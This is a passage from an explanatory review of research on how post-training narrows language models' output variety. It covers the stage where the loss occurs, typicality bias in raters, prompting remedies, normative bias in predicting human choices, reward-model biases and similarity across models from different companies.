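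Kirk and colleagues compared RLHF with supervised fine-tuning, so their results can't show how much variety the model had lost by the end of supervised fine-tuning. Karouzos and colleagues still cite this work as evidence that post-trained models produce less varied output than base models.

### Thirteen checkpoints of one model

To see that earlier loss, researchers need the base model and a saved copy, or checkpoint, from the end of each later stage. The Allen Institute for AI released all of these for its Olmo 3 models. Karouzos and colleagues tested 13 of the checkpoints, each with 7 billion parameters, on 15 tasks that included summaries, programs, mathematics, stories and questions about contested values. Besides the base model, the checkpoints belong to three lines of training:

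- Models in the Think line write out their reasoning before they answer. For supervised fine-tuning they imitated about 2.3 million worked answers by two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1.
- Models in the Instruct line answer directly. They imitated about 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources, including several of OpenAI's GPT models.
- The RL-Zero models skipped both supervised fine-tuning and DPO. Their developer applied reinforcement learning straight to the base model, on tasks with checkable rewards.

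The Think and Instruct lines both continued with DPO and then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The table shows how much variety in meaning each stage removed or restored, as a percentage of the base model's variety, averaged over the 15 tasks. For the Think models, it covers only the final answers, not the written reasoning.

| Stage | Think | Instruct | RL-Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
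| Supervised fine-tuning | −62 | −38 | skipped |
| DPO | −4 | −23 | skipped |
| Reinforcement learning | +4 | −5 | −7 |
| Variety kept at the end | 38 | 34 | 93 |

Sampling temperature accounts for little of this loss. Sampling the base model at 0.6 instead of the recommended 1.0 lowered its variety in meaning by about 11%, so the measured losses would have been slightly larger at the recommended setting.

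The Think and Instruct lines end in nearly the same place, but almost all of the Think line's loss happens during supervised fine-tuning. Preference training looks harmless there partly because supervised fine-tuning had left less variety to remove. DPO removed 4 of the 38 points remaining in the Think line, or about a tenth, and 23 of the 62 remaining in the Instruct line, or more than a third. On XSum, a set of news articles to summarize, DPO removed about 70% of the Instruct model's remaining variety. Kirk and colleagues also found their large drop in summaries.

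The Instruct column shows a model trained from the Think model after its supervised fine-tuning, rather than from the base model. Variety had already fallen by 62% at that point, and a second round of supervised fine-tuning, with examples from more sources, brought it back up to 38% below the base model. Supervised fine-tuning can evidently restore variety as well as remove it. Karouzos and colleagues think the wider range of sources is the likely reason, though they acknowledge that the recovery also reflects the effects of retraining a model that had already narrowed. The Think and Instruct examples also differ in whether they include reasoning, so the recovery can't be attributed to the sources alone.

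The 93% for RL-Zero should also be read with caution, because these models kept their variety but improved much less than the finished Think model. They solved 50–61% of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K on the first attempt, compared with 93% for Think, and their stories were about as good as the base model's. The narrowing may also be concentrated on the problems used in training. In *Detecting RLVR Training Data via Structural Convergence of Reasoning*, Zhang, Yue and colleagues (2026) applied reinforcement learning with checkable rewards to a base model from Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 family and drew 32 answers to each of 300 training problems. Variety in wording, meaning and logic fell steadily during training. The reasoning also became more rigid on problems the model had not seen, but less so.

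RL-Zero shows that reinforcement learning does not have to destroy variety. But its training involved no preference judgments, so it can't show what preference training applied directly to a base model would do, and none of the 13 checkpoints tests that.

### The same answer in new words

Karouzos and colleagues grouped each model's answers to a prompt by meaning. The base model's 16 answers averaged the equivalent of about 3.4 equally common kinds of answer, while the finished Think and Instruct models averaged about 1.8. Variety in wording held steady or increased. In the Think line's stories, the wording score rose from 0.23 to 0.80 while the meaning score fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Part of the rise may be because base models tend to repeat themselves, which lowers their wording scores. Still, the pattern resembles the four rewordings of "Yes. Pedestrians would be safer". A researcher who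 counted only distinct phrases would have concluded that post-training made the stories more diverse.

The losses were especially large on PRISM, a set of prompts that includes contested topics. Both finished models kept only 22% of the base model's variety in meaning, and the effective number of answers fell from 4.6 to 1.6. Most of the loss happened during imitation, which removed 75% of the base model's variety in the Think line and 65% in the Instruct line. DPO removed a further 3% and 11%, respectively.

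These figures do not establish that dissenting opinions disappeared. On the measure of logical conflict, where a score above 1 means that contradictions predominate, the base model scored 1.09, the finished Think model 1.04 and the finished Instruct model 0.95. Karouzos and colleagues take the Instruct result as a sign that stances had narrowed too, but a move from slightly above neutral to slightly below it seems weak evidence for that.

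The base model's answers to these prompts were also poor. GPT-4.1 mini, acting as judge, preferred the finished models' answers more than 90% of the time, so an unknown part of the lost 78% was not worth keeping. The same caveat applies to stories, where the effective number per prompt fell from 6.9 to 2.6 but the judge preferred the finished models' stories in 97% of comparisons. Someone who read a single story would probably prefer the finished model's, and would have to read several to notice the lost variety.

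### Fewer errors or fewer good answers

When a program can check the answers, researchers can separate the removal of errors from the loss of variety among correct answers. Karouzos and colleagues did this for six tasks by measuring the average difference in meaning among all 16 answers to a prompt, and then among only the correct ones. If training had only removed errors, the average difference among correct answers would not have changed.

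The table compares the base model with the finished Instruct model. The last column divides the drop in variety among right answers by the drop among all answers, which gives a rough estimate of how much of the loss is real narrowing.

| Task | All answers, base → Instruct | Right answers, base → Instruct | Real narrowing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following format instructions (IFEval) | 0.349 → 0.154 | 0.333 → 0.155 | 91% |
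| Algebra (MATH) | 0.146 → 0.057 | 0.119 → 0.057 | 70% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 0.172 → 0.078 | 0.135 → 0.074 | 65% |
| Short programs (MBPP) | 0.291 → 0.069 | 0.196 → 0.058 | 62% |
| Geometry (MATH) | 0.198 → 0.101 | 0.145 → 0.087 | 60% |
| Short programs (HumanEval) | 0.411 → 0.093 | 0.123 → 0.091 | 10% |

Karouzos and colleagues quote somewhat different shares. The largest discrepancy is for MBPP, where they describe 38% of the loss as real narrowing, but based on their averages, 38% appears to be the share due to removed errors.

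On HumanEval, nearly all of the lost variety consisted of programs that did not work. On the other five tasks, most of the loss remained when only correct answers were compared. This comparison is imperfect because it can only include prompts with at least two correct answers. The base model solved few of the HumanEval problems, so its correct answers probably come from the easier ones, where there may be less room to differ.

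Varied attempts at a math problem can help even someone who wants only the right answer. The base model got 56% of the GSM8K problems right on its first attempt, but taking the most common of its 16 answers raised this to 80%. The same procedure raised the Think model's score by only 0.4 points, because its answers were already good and so alike that the extra 15 added almost no information.

This method doesn't work for questions about contested values, because there is no list of right answers to filter by. Critics of normalization care most about these questions, and it remains unknown how much of the variety in the answers is useful.

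Karouzos and colleagues also tested whether reasoning before answering was responsible, by making the Think models answer at once. They report that this restored no variety on any task, but their figures support this only for contested values and stories, not for summaries. Without the reasoning, the variety of the finished Think model's Reddit summaries doubled from 0.16 to 0.32, close to the base model's 0.35. However, the judge preferred these summaries to the reference summaries only 12.5% of the time, down from 38%, so some of the recovered variety may be bad summarizing.

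### Imitation or preference

The Think line lost most of its variety before preference training began. Much of the loss that people blame on preference training seems to come from supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates a narrow set of example answers, often written by other models. This limits how much the mathematics of reward can explain, because supervised fine-tuning doesn't maximize a reward. It also complicates Kouros's argument that RLHF raters are the people whose judgments become a standard. Those raters may still have an indirect influence, because OpenAI had trained GPT-4 with RLHF before other developers used its answers as examples. A model that imitates those answers may pick up the preferences of OpenAI's raters.

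Researchers disagree about which stage causes the loss. Liu (2026), in *The Alignment Tax*, concludes that it is DPO, based on a series of models built on Mistral 7B. Liu drew ten answers to each question in TruthfulQA, a test based on common misconceptions, and counted the questions for which all ten answers fell into one group. The share was 0.0% for the base model, 1.5% after supervised fine-tuning and 4.0% after DPO. The models' average uncertainty about the next token fell from 1.175 to 1.055 after supervised fine-tuning, then by a larger amount, to 0.776, after DPO.

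Liu's count includes only questions on which a model's answers agree completely, so it does not change if a model goes from five kinds of answer to two. Liu's main method also groups answers by shared pairs of words, which makes it closer to a measure of wording than of meaning. An aligned model's answers agreed completely on 40% of the full set of questions by this method, and on 79% by a method based on meaning. The stage-by-stage count could therefore miss a large loss of variety in meaning during supervised fine-tuning.

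The size of the effect also varied widely between models. Alibaba's Qwen3-14B went from 1.0% as a base model to 28.5% as an assistant, while a finished Tülu 3 model reached only 0.5%. Liu attributes such differences to how developers train their models. But Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, also tested Tülu 3 and found its answers very similar to one another. They drew 50 answers to each of 100 open-ended requests, such as one for a metaphor about time, from Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. After supervised fine-tuning, the average similarity between answers was already above 0.7 for most requests, on a scale where 1 means identical. DPO and reinforcement learning raised it only modestly. The requests with the most uniform answers after one stage nearly always had the most uniform answers after the next.

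These results conflict less than they seem to, because they come from different prompts and definitions of sameness. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* distinguishes variety in a model's next-token predictions from variety in its whole answers, and finds that supervised and reward-based training affect the two differently. For variety in meaning, the evidence from Olmo 3 and Tülu 3 suggests that most of the narrowing has appeared by the end of supervised fine-tuning. DPO can cause considerably more narrowing when the model still has variety to lose.

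### Whether the examples are really to blame

When a model loses variety during supervised fine-tuning, the training examples are not necessarily the cause. Fortier and colleagues argue that base models already strongly favor certain outputs, and that fine-tuning brings out these preferences. They fine-tuned the base version of Llama 3.1 8B on 950 general examples and 30 metaphors, none of them about the five topics they planned to test. The model still came to favor particular comparisons for most of those topics, such as time as a river.

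They then added one metaphor for each topic to the examples. When this was the metaphor the model already favored most, it appeared in 48–92% of the model's answers on the topic, compared with 1–12% when it was the sixth favorite. A single implausible example, in which time was a sandwich, had no visible effect, and the model still called time a river in 48% of its answers.

Fortier and colleagues made the base model's completions converge without any fine-tuning. When the prompt only introduced a metaphor about time, the completions compared time to things as different as rubber bands and worms. When they put "Sure! Happy to help." in front, 87% of the completions compared time to a river.

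This is good evidence that narrow examples are not the whole explanation, but it does not rule them out as a partial cause. Five to seven copies of the sandwich metaphor were enough to teach it to the model, and real training sets contain millions of examples with plenty of repetition. Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, report that Hamilton and Mimno traced one recurring story pattern, involving the name Elias and a lighthouse, to 3,053 stories in an open model's post-training data. Fortier and colleagues also found that the favorite comparison sometimes changed between the base version of Llama 3.1 and its fine-tuned versions. A base model may have several favorites, in which case the examples help determine which one the fine-tuned model uses most.

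Their result also affects how to interpret the 62% loss in the Think line. The variety of a base model's output depends on the prompt, and a bare prompt could belong to many kinds of document. Some of the measured loss may occur because the trained model treats every prompt as a request to an assistant, a change that a few words in the prompt can partly imitate. The direct evidence for this covers only metaphors on five topics, which is too little to estimate how large that part is.

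### Models that vary too much

A model's variety can also be compared with that of people instead of a base model. In *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) measured how often two independent answers to the same question agree, then divided the model's rate by the human rate. A ratio of 2 means that the model offers half as many effective choices as people do, and a ratio below 1 means that it varies more than they do.

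They tested four small assistants, two from Google's Gemma family and two from Alibaba's Qwen family, on questions from three large opinion surveys. Each prompt described a demographic group and asked for one of the listed answers. Three gave answers that were too uniform, with typical ratios between 1.6 and 2.9, while the fourth started close to 1.

Skobelev and colleagues then fine-tuned all four models on real people's answers. With few examples, the assistant that had started close to the human level became much too uniform, with a ratio of 2.2 on one survey. Beyond roughly 3,000 examples, the typical ratio for every model on every survey was within 10% of 1. Supervised fine-tuning evidently does not inherently narrow answers, but it will probably do so if all the examples come from two closely related models.

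On programming problems, both Qwen models began with more variety than the human programmers, and fine-tuning on human solutions brought them closer to the human level. This is the clearest sign that assistants can be too varied as well as too uniform. But some of the models' extra variety may come from mistakes. The human programs had all passed the tests, while the models' programs only had to be valid Python, and there are many more ways to write a program that fails than one that passes.

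Measuring variety against human answers also changes what counts as a loss. If 90% of a group gives one answer to a survey question, a base model that splits its answers evenly is more varied than the group but misrepresents it. A fall in variety from that level could bring the model's answers closer to the group's.

### What outsiders can't measure in closed models

Researchers don't need the base model to find out that an assistant repeats itself. Mozo Quesada and colleagues studied stories from 20 models in four languages. Under ordinary prompting, two characters drawn at random from a model's stories had, on average, a 7.3% chance of sharing a first name, the rate expected if the model chose among about 14 equally common names. This rate could also be compared with the rate among novelists' characters or people on a given street. But researchers can't tell from a finished assistant's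 names alone whether the base model already favored a name such as Elias, or whether the assistant learned it from example stories or came to prefer it because raters did.

To separate these possibilities, researchers have to give the same prompts to the base model and to a checkpoint from each later stage. They also need the training data to find out why a stage had its effect. But Zhang and colleagues note that many recent open releases include only the finished reasoning model, without the base checkpoint or the reinforcement learning data.

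Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers of leading closed assistants generally keep their base models and intermediate checkpoints private, so outsiders can't say what share of variety these assistants have lost or at which stage. The Olmo 3 figures are a poor substitute because they come from a model with 7 billion parameters and one developer's choice of examples, and Liu's results range from almost no collapse to a severe one. Claude 3.5 Haiku's tendency to name nurses Sarah could have begun at any stage, including before post-training.

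## Whether answers move toward the average, the most common or the approved

A model that names nearly every nurse Sarah has lost variety, but measuring how much it has lost doesn't show why its answers moved toward that name. Answers should move toward a statistical norm on Mader's reading of normalization, and toward a prescriptive norm on Kelly's. Researchers can test these readings against each other only where the two norms differ, and "statistical norm" can itself mean either the average or the most common.

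### Three possible targets

Imagine asking 100 people how many hours they exercised last week, and getting these (invented) answers:

| Hours of exercise | 0 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 40 | 15 | 20 | 25 |

The mean is 2 hours, although nobody exercised for exactly 2 hours. The most common answer, or mode, is 0. Suppose also that raters like the answer 5 best because they think people should exercise.

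A language model could be asked many times to answer as one of these people. Its answer will be 2 every time if training pulls it toward the mean, 0 if toward the mode, and 5 if toward what raters approve of. In all three cases the effective number of answers falls from about 3.7 to 1, so a measure of output diversity can't distinguish between them.

Names, jokes and metaphors have no mean unless a researcher first turns their features into numbers, as Rios-Sialer did with the nurse stories. So for much of what assistants write, "moving toward the average" can only be a loose way of saying "moving toward what is common".

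"Most common" is ambiguous too, since it can mean most common in text or most common among people. A base model learns from text, and people may write more about the weeks when they exercised than about the weeks when they didn't. The base model's most likely answer could then be 5, even though the most common answer among people is 0.

### Raters who prefer familiar text

*Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) makes the main case that answers move toward the most common one. It proposes that raters have a "typicality bias", meaning that they prefer familiar, predictable text even when it is no better than the alternative. Psychologists have found that people come to like things they encounter often, and that they judge text to be truer and better when it is easy to process.

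To test the idea, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which human raters scored each answer for correctness and, separately, for overall helpfulness. They found 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with the same correctness score. They measured typicality as the average log probability per token that a base model gave each answer. The more typical answer tended to get the higher helpfulness score, and did so about 59% of the time when the gap in typicality was one standard deviation. Two base models gave similar results.

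Two equally correct answers can still differ in quality. One may be clearer or keep closer to the question, and a base model would probably also give that answer a higher probability. Raters could be choosing it for its clarity rather than its typicality. The test is therefore good evidence that raters prefer text to which base models give high probability, but weaker evidence that they prefer it because it is familiar.

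Zhang and colleagues also found that in four other preference datasets, the preferred answer was the more probable one 54–62% of the time. They couldn't match these pairs for correctness, and in one dataset GPT-4 had made the comparisons instead of people.

If the bias is real, its effect on a trained model follows from the formula for the best-scoring model. Write *t*(*y*) for how good an answer really is, and let the reward add a bonus for typicality with weight α:

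*r*(*y*) = *t*(*y*) + α log *q*(*y*),

where *q*(*y*) is again the answer's probability under the reference model. The formula multiplies *q*(*y*) by e^(*r*(*y*)/β). The bonus contributes e^((α/β) log *q*(*y*)), which is just *q*(*y*) raised to the power α/β. Combining the two factors gives

*p*\*(*y*) = *q*(*y*)^(1 + α/β) e^(*t*(*y*)/β) / *Z*.

When several answers are equally good, the factor containing *t* is the same for all of them, so it doesn't affect their relative probabilities. Those depend only on the reference model's probabilities raised to a power greater than 1, which shifts probability from rare answers to common ones.

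Suppose a reference model tells three equally good jokes 50%, 30% and 20% of the time. If α is 0.2 and β is 0.1, the power is 3. The cubes of the three probabilities are 0.125, 0.027 and 0.008, and dividing each by their sum gives 78%, 17% and 5%. Halving β raises the power to 5 and the first joke's share to 92%. Without the bias, the jokes would keep their original shares.

A perfect reward model would not prevent this, because the bias is in the judgments that the reward model learns to predict. Skobelev and colleagues point out that more comparisons would not help either, since those would come from people with the same bias.

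The strength of the effect in practice is much less clear. Zhang and colleagues estimated α at 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with the other, but they used the average log probability per token, whereas *q* in the formula is the probability of a whole answer. For an answer of 200 tokens, log *q* is 200 times the per-token average, so α has to be divided by 200, which makes it about 0.003. The power is then about 1.03 with a β of 0.1, which has almost no effect, and only about 1.3 with a β of 0.01. A one-token answer needs no such correction, and the power at a β of 0.1 would be 6.7 if a weight estimated from long answers also holds for short ones. Typicality bias therefore better explains why a model keeps naming the same American state than why it keeps choosing the same name for a character in a long story.

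### Recovering variety with a different prompt

Zhang and colleagues also proposed a remedy that needs no further training. For example, the user asks for five jokes about coffee with the probability of each, instead of a single joke. They reason that a collapsed model gives the most typical reply to any prompt, which is one particular joke when the user requests a single joke but a varied set when the user requests a distribution of jokes.

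This prompt produced poems, stories and jokes with 1.6 to 2.1 times as much variety in meaning as a direct request did. People also rated how different pairs of outputs were, on a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar). The average rating rose from 1.83 with direct requests to 3.01 with the new prompt for jokes, from 1.90 to 2.39 for poems, and from 2.74 to 3.06 for stories. The method needs more computation for each request, and smaller models sometimes wrote worse when they used it.

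The probabilities may not contribute much. Asking for five jokes without probabilities raised the rating to 2.93, although the same kind of request helped much less with poems and hardly at all with stories. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that Verbalized Sampling did about as well as a plain request for all the answers, or worse. On simple questions with many right answers, OpenAI's GPT-4o reached 93% coverage in 100 answers with the plain request and 78% with the original Verbalized Sampling prompt.

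When Zhang and colleagues asked models directly for the name of an American state, the answers were mostly a few states such as California and Texas, the two most populous. When they asked Claude 4 Sonnet for states with a probability for each, its probabilities closely matched how often each state appears in RedPajama, a large open collection of training text. The model had retained fairly accurate information about how common each state is in text, but direct requests produced mainly the most common ones.

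The new prompt's success doesn't show that raters caused the collapse, because the prompt might work just as well if something else did. The results by training stage suggest that much of the collapse had another cause. For poems by a 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model, the diversity score was 45.4% for the base model, 20.8% after supervised fine-tuning and 10.8% after DPO. About 70% of the loss occurred before the model learned from comparisons between answers. DPO then halved the remaining diversity, so the raters' taste could still account for a good part of the later loss. With the new prompt, the score stayed at around 30% after every stage.

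Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, found a similar pattern when they measured predictability directly. They generated short stories with two families of 7-billion-parameter models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, at each stage of training, and used each family's base model to measure how surprising the other family's stories were. After supervised fine-tuning, OLMo-2's stories were 9.2% less surprising per token, and Zephyr's were 24.9% less surprising. After DPO the figures were 7.0% and 24.0%, so by this measure the preference stage had not made the stories more predictable and, if anything, had made them slightly less so.

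But stories written after DPO were more predictable to each family's own finished model than stories written before it. Preference training seems to have moved each family toward its own style rather than toward common text in general. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that comparisons pull models mainly toward what is typical, at least for these two families and ten story prompts.

Characters' names provide similar evidence. Mozo Quesada and colleagues say that names such as Elara appear orders of magnitude more often in models' fiction than in human writing. A model that favored the names most common among people would be unlikely to choose Elara. The name may have been common in the examples that models were trained to imitate, or in a base model's likely responses to a request for a story, but in either case the norm would come from the training process rather than from any human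 population.

### Predicting what people do

People often do things they would not recommend, so their behavior can help distinguish what is common from what is approved. In *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026) compared how well open models predicted 10,050 decisions people made in multi-round games. They used 120 pairs of models, each consisting of a base model and an assistant from the same developer.

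In the bargaining game, two players take turns proposing how to divide a sum of money that loses value with each delay. In the persuasion game, a buyer decides whether to trust a seller who profits from every sale, even of bad goods. In a third game, players negotiate a price. The other two are the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if neither betrays than if both do, and a coordination game called the Battle of the Sexes.

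The researchers gave each model the rules and the transcript up to a decision, and recorded the probabilities it gave to the possible choices, such as "accept" and "reject", rather than having it play. They calculated how well these probabilities correlated with what people had chosen, and counted which model in each pair did better. They left out comparisons where either model put too little probability on the permitted choices, or where both predicted badly.

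To find the limits of the effect, they repeated the comparison with matrix games played only once and with choices between two lotteries.

| Decisions to predict | Base model better | Assistant better |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | 75 | 4 |
| Persuasion | 32 | 4 |
| Negotiation | 25 | 1 |
| Repeated matrix games | 81 | 13 |
| One-shot matrix games | 14 | 57 |
| Lotteries | 28 | 62 |

In the repeated games, the base models won 213 comparisons to the assistants' 22. They still won about five to one when both models received the same prompt. They also won 105 of 108 comparisons in bargaining and negotiation when the prompt told the models to predict what a human would do, so the assistants did not lose simply because they answered what a player *should* do.

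Shapira and colleagues conclude that alignment gives models a "normative bias". Raters approve of answers that are cooperative, fair and socially appropriate, so a model trained on their judgments learns to predict such behaviour, but real players also bluff and take revenge. In a lottery or a game played only once, people have nothing to avenge and no reputation to protect, so they stay closer to what theory recommends and the assistants predict them better. The same reversal occurs within the bargaining game, where assistants won 61 to 32 in the first round and lost 82 to 4 from the second round on.

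This is a reasonable explanation, but it uses "normative" in two senses. For the one-shot games, the researchers measured how close predictions came to the Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. The assistants' predictions correlated with it at 0.41 on average and the base models' at 0.28. But the equilibrium in a single Prisoner's Dilemma is betrayal, which raters who value cooperation would be unlikely to endorse. The result suggests a pull toward the textbook answer, which is also a prescriptive norm but comes from game theory and not obviously from anyone's approval.

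Correlation is also a poor way to detect a bias toward kindness. If a model overestimated the chance of cooperation by 20 percentage points at every decision, its correlation with people's choices would be the same as without that error. The assistants could therefore greatly overpredict good behaviour without losing any comparisons, and they may have lost the 213 for another reason. Comparing each model's predicted rate of cooperation with the actual rate would be a better test.

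One such reason might be the transcripts. A base model continues a record of several rounds as it would any other document, by following its patterns. For example, a player who has rejected three low offers will probably reject the fourth. If post-training makes models somewhat worse at following such patterns, assistants would do well in one-shot games and badly from the second round onward, which is what happened. Shapira and colleagues argue that the assistants' wins rule out a general loss of ability. They are right, but this explanation requires the loss of only one ability.

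The assistants had also undergone supervised fine-tuning, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of preference judgments. The study is strong evidence that post-training moves models away from how people play repeated games, but only moderate evidence about where it moves them.

### Between the average and the ideal

A more direct way to separate the usual from the approved is to ask about both. In 2017 Adam Bear and Joshua Knobe asked people about average, ideal and normal amounts, and found that the amount people called normal tended to lie between the other two.

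*A Theory of Response Sampling in LLMs* (Sivaprasad, Kaushik and colleagues, 2025) reports the same drift in language models. The researchers asked models for the average amount of something and the ideal amount, and then, in a separate conversation, for a single figure (the "sample"). If models only reproduced what they took to be usual, the samples should fall above and below the average about equally often. According to the researchers' own summary, *A Theory of LLM Sampling* (2025), the samples of 15 models on 500 concepts leaned toward the ideal. The lean was stronger in larger models and in those with RLHF or instruction tuning, a kind of supervised fine-tuning. In one case study, GPT-4 played a doctor and recommended recovery times shorter than average significantly more often than chance would predict.

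The evidence was much weaker in an earlier version of the work, *Exploring Value Biases* (2024), which tested GPT-4 on everyday quantities. The sample fell on the ideal side of the average in 24 of 36 categories, which would happen by chance about 3% of the time if each side were equally likely. But many of the samples make no sense as answers:

| Category | Average | Ideal | Sample |
|---|---|---|---|
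| Calories in a day | 2,400 | 2,000 | 3.7 |
| Hours of sleep in a night | 7.4 | 7.7 | 3.2 |
| Times to check a phone in a day | 79.35 | 22.24 | 3.6 |
| Percentage of students cheating on an exam | 67.3 | 0 | 3.35 |
| Times to swear in a day | 80 | 0 | 2.97 |

The study counts GPT-4's answer of 3.7 calories a day as a move toward the ideal of 2,000 because both numbers are below the average of 2,400, even though 3.7 is far from 2,000. The prompt asked for the first number that came to mind, and GPT-4 seems to have given a small number regardless of the question. Its answer was between 2 and 6 in 32 of the 36 categories.

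We can check how much this habit matters by scoring a hypothetical model that always answers 3. The ideal is below the average in 30 of the 36 categories, and in most of those the average is above 3, so 3 is usually on the same side of the average as the ideal. This happens in 26 categories, two more than with GPT-4's answers. The early result is therefore no evidence of a pull toward the ideal. Testing more concepts would not by itself fix this if models kept giving small numbers and most ideals were below the averages.

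Another of the experiments avoids this problem. The researchers invented a hobby called "glubbing" and gave the model the weekly hours of 100 people, which averaged about 45, along with a grade for each person. In one condition more hours earned better grades, and in another fewer hours did. The model estimated the average correctly in both conditions, but when it was asked for the first number that came to mind, its answer shifted toward whichever end had the good grades. The shifts went in opposite directions in the two conditions, so a habit of giving small numbers can't explain them.

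This is the study's best evidence that an ideal can move a model's answers without affecting its knowledge of the facts. But the prompt in the first condition also said that doctors recommend as much glubbing as possible, which may have served as a hint about which number to give. The prompt supplied the ideal in this test, and the researchers leave open whether the ideals for real concepts come from the original training text or from post-training.

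### When the common and the approved compete

The evidence for typicality and the evidence for approval need not conflict, because the formula with the typicality bonus includes both factors. If the reference model in the exercise example gives each answer as often as the 100 people did, it gives 0 hours 40% of the time and 5 hours 25% of the time. If α and β are both 0.1 and raters think the two answers equally good, the trained model will give 0 hours about two and a half times as often as 5 hours.

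Now suppose that raters slightly prefer 5, enough to choose it 55 times in 100 if both answers were equally familiar. The trained model will then output 5 nearly three times as often as 0. With a β this small, frequency determines the answer mainly when raters have almost no preference.

This suggests that the direction depends on the task. Answers probably move toward a statistical norm, the answers to which the reference model already gave the highest probability, when many answers are about equally good, as with jokes, metaphors or the name of a state. They probably move toward a prescriptive norm when raters care about the difference, as with fairness, health or politeness. None of the evidence suggests that they move toward the mean. This division is only an inference from the formula and from studies of quite different tasks. Nobody has yet tested it by tracking one model across training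 stages on questions where the mean, the mode and the approved answer all differ.

The two norms are also less separate than they appear in the exercise example. If typicality bias exists, raters approve of an answer partly because it is common, and training then turns their approval into a standard. This is a small, mechanical version of the move from "is" to "ought" that Hacking described.

### Whose approval it is

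A reward model's scores can differ from the raters' own judgments. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, built pairs of answers that differed mainly in one of five features: length, list-like structure, jargon, flattery or vagueness. Four reward models and three commercial assistants acting as judges disagreed with the majority choice of three people in 39.4% of cases.

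Reward models' scores mostly matched people's preference for lists, but they conflicted with people's choices more than half the time on jargon and vagueness. The assistants chose the flattering answer about 75–85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time. The researchers constructed the pairs to expose such faults, so the 39.4% figure doesn't estimate how often reward models go wrong on ordinary answers.

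Bharadwaj and colleagues traced part of the problem to the reward models' training data. When only one of two answers contained jargon, raters chose the one with jargon 54.4% of the time. In ordinary answers, jargon often comes with real knowledge, so the raters may have been responding to the knowledge. If so, a reward model that learns to score jargon itself highly will pass on a preference the raters never had.

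The link to anyone's approval is weaker still when a language model replaces the human raters. Nik Khah and Bahreini had their models judge stories as well as write them. Post-training did not detectably increase the judges' preference for predictable stories, although the study was small enough to have missed a modest increase. It did make their judgments depend more on a story's length and on which story came first. When asked which of two texts was "more creative", the trained judges could no longer reliably tell a story from its own words in random order, and one preferred the scrambled version 87% of the time.

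These were small models, and the same judges passed the test when asked which text was "better". Still, the prescriptive norm in many assistants is what a scoring model rewards, which only approximates what raters approve of. The scoring model has learned imperfectly from the choices of a particular group of raters, or from another model. *A Theory of LLM Sampling* adds that models' ideals often conflict with people's. A critic who says that an assistant imposes society's norms may therefore be overstating the influence of those norms, since some of what it imposes is a standard that no part of society holds.

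## How far the narrowing spreads across models and to people

Critics of normalization describe norms that hold across a society, where people meet them in many places and may be penalized for departing from them. A standard that only one company's assistant follows is a house style. Language models would spread a society-wide norm only if models from different companies tended to give similar answers and people adopted those answers in their own writing, speech or judgment.

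### Similar answers from different companies

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) examined how similarly different models answer real users' requests. They extracted 26,070 queries with many acceptable answers from a collection of chatbot conversations. More than half of these queries asked for creative writing. They put 100 of the queries to more than 70 models, 50 times each, and compared the embeddings of the answers. On their similarity scale, identical answers score 1, and answers to unrelated queries usually score between 0.1 and 0.2.

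Among the 25 models described in detail, repeated answers from the same model to the same query had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers from different models were nearly as alike, with averages from 0.71 to 0.82 depending on the pair. DeepSeek-V3, from a Chinese company, and OpenAI's GPT-4o averaged 0.81. When asked to describe a range of iPhone cases, both used the phrases "Elevate your iPhone with our" and "with bold, eye-catching".

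A score of 0.1 is too low a baseline for these scores, because two answers to the same query share a topic, a language and often a length even when their ideas differ. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) therefore measured the similarity between answers that express different ideas, such as one comparing time to a river and another comparing it to a thief. The median was 0.70 to 0.72. The least similar pairs of models in the original study are thus about as alike as answers that express different ideas on one topic, and the most similar pairs score roughly 0.1 higher.

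Repetition within a model is easier to confirm. About 61% of same-model pairs scored above 0.8 even under a sampling method meant to increase variety, compared with 20–32% of the pairs that expressed different ideas. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that their baseline may be too high because it comes from models' answers, and any style the models share would raise it. Jiang and colleagues now describe the comparison with unrelated queries as only a reference for the scale.

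The metaphors about time show agreement between companies without relying on embeddings. Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model read each answer and record what it compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of 750 answers from 15 models made by Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, and in 90.2% of 2,150 answers from 43 open-weight models in the original study. (Time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tried, so other topics would probably give lower figures.)

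But the river is one of the oldest human metaphors for time, and nobody knows what share of people would choose it. If the share were close to 80%, the models would be reproducing a statistical norm that people already had. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small online pilot to collect human answers, but did not use the responses as a baseline because they suspected language models had written most of them.

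### Shared data and shared judges

Jiang and colleagues do not settle what causes the similarity, because developers keep the details of their training private. They mention that companies may use the same sources of data, or that text from one model may end up in another's training data. Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) give the second possibility some support in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, where they found that models trained on another model's text inherit many of its characteristic features.

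Similar ways of scoring answers could also push models in the same direction. To study this, Jiang and colleagues collected 31,250 human judgments, with 25 people rating each of 750 answers and 25 comparisons made for each of 500 pairs. People often disagreed about which of two answers was better. The researchers compared the average human ratings with scores from 56 language models, six reward models and four models acting as judges. The models' scores followed human ratings less closely when answers were similar in quality or when people disagreed about them.

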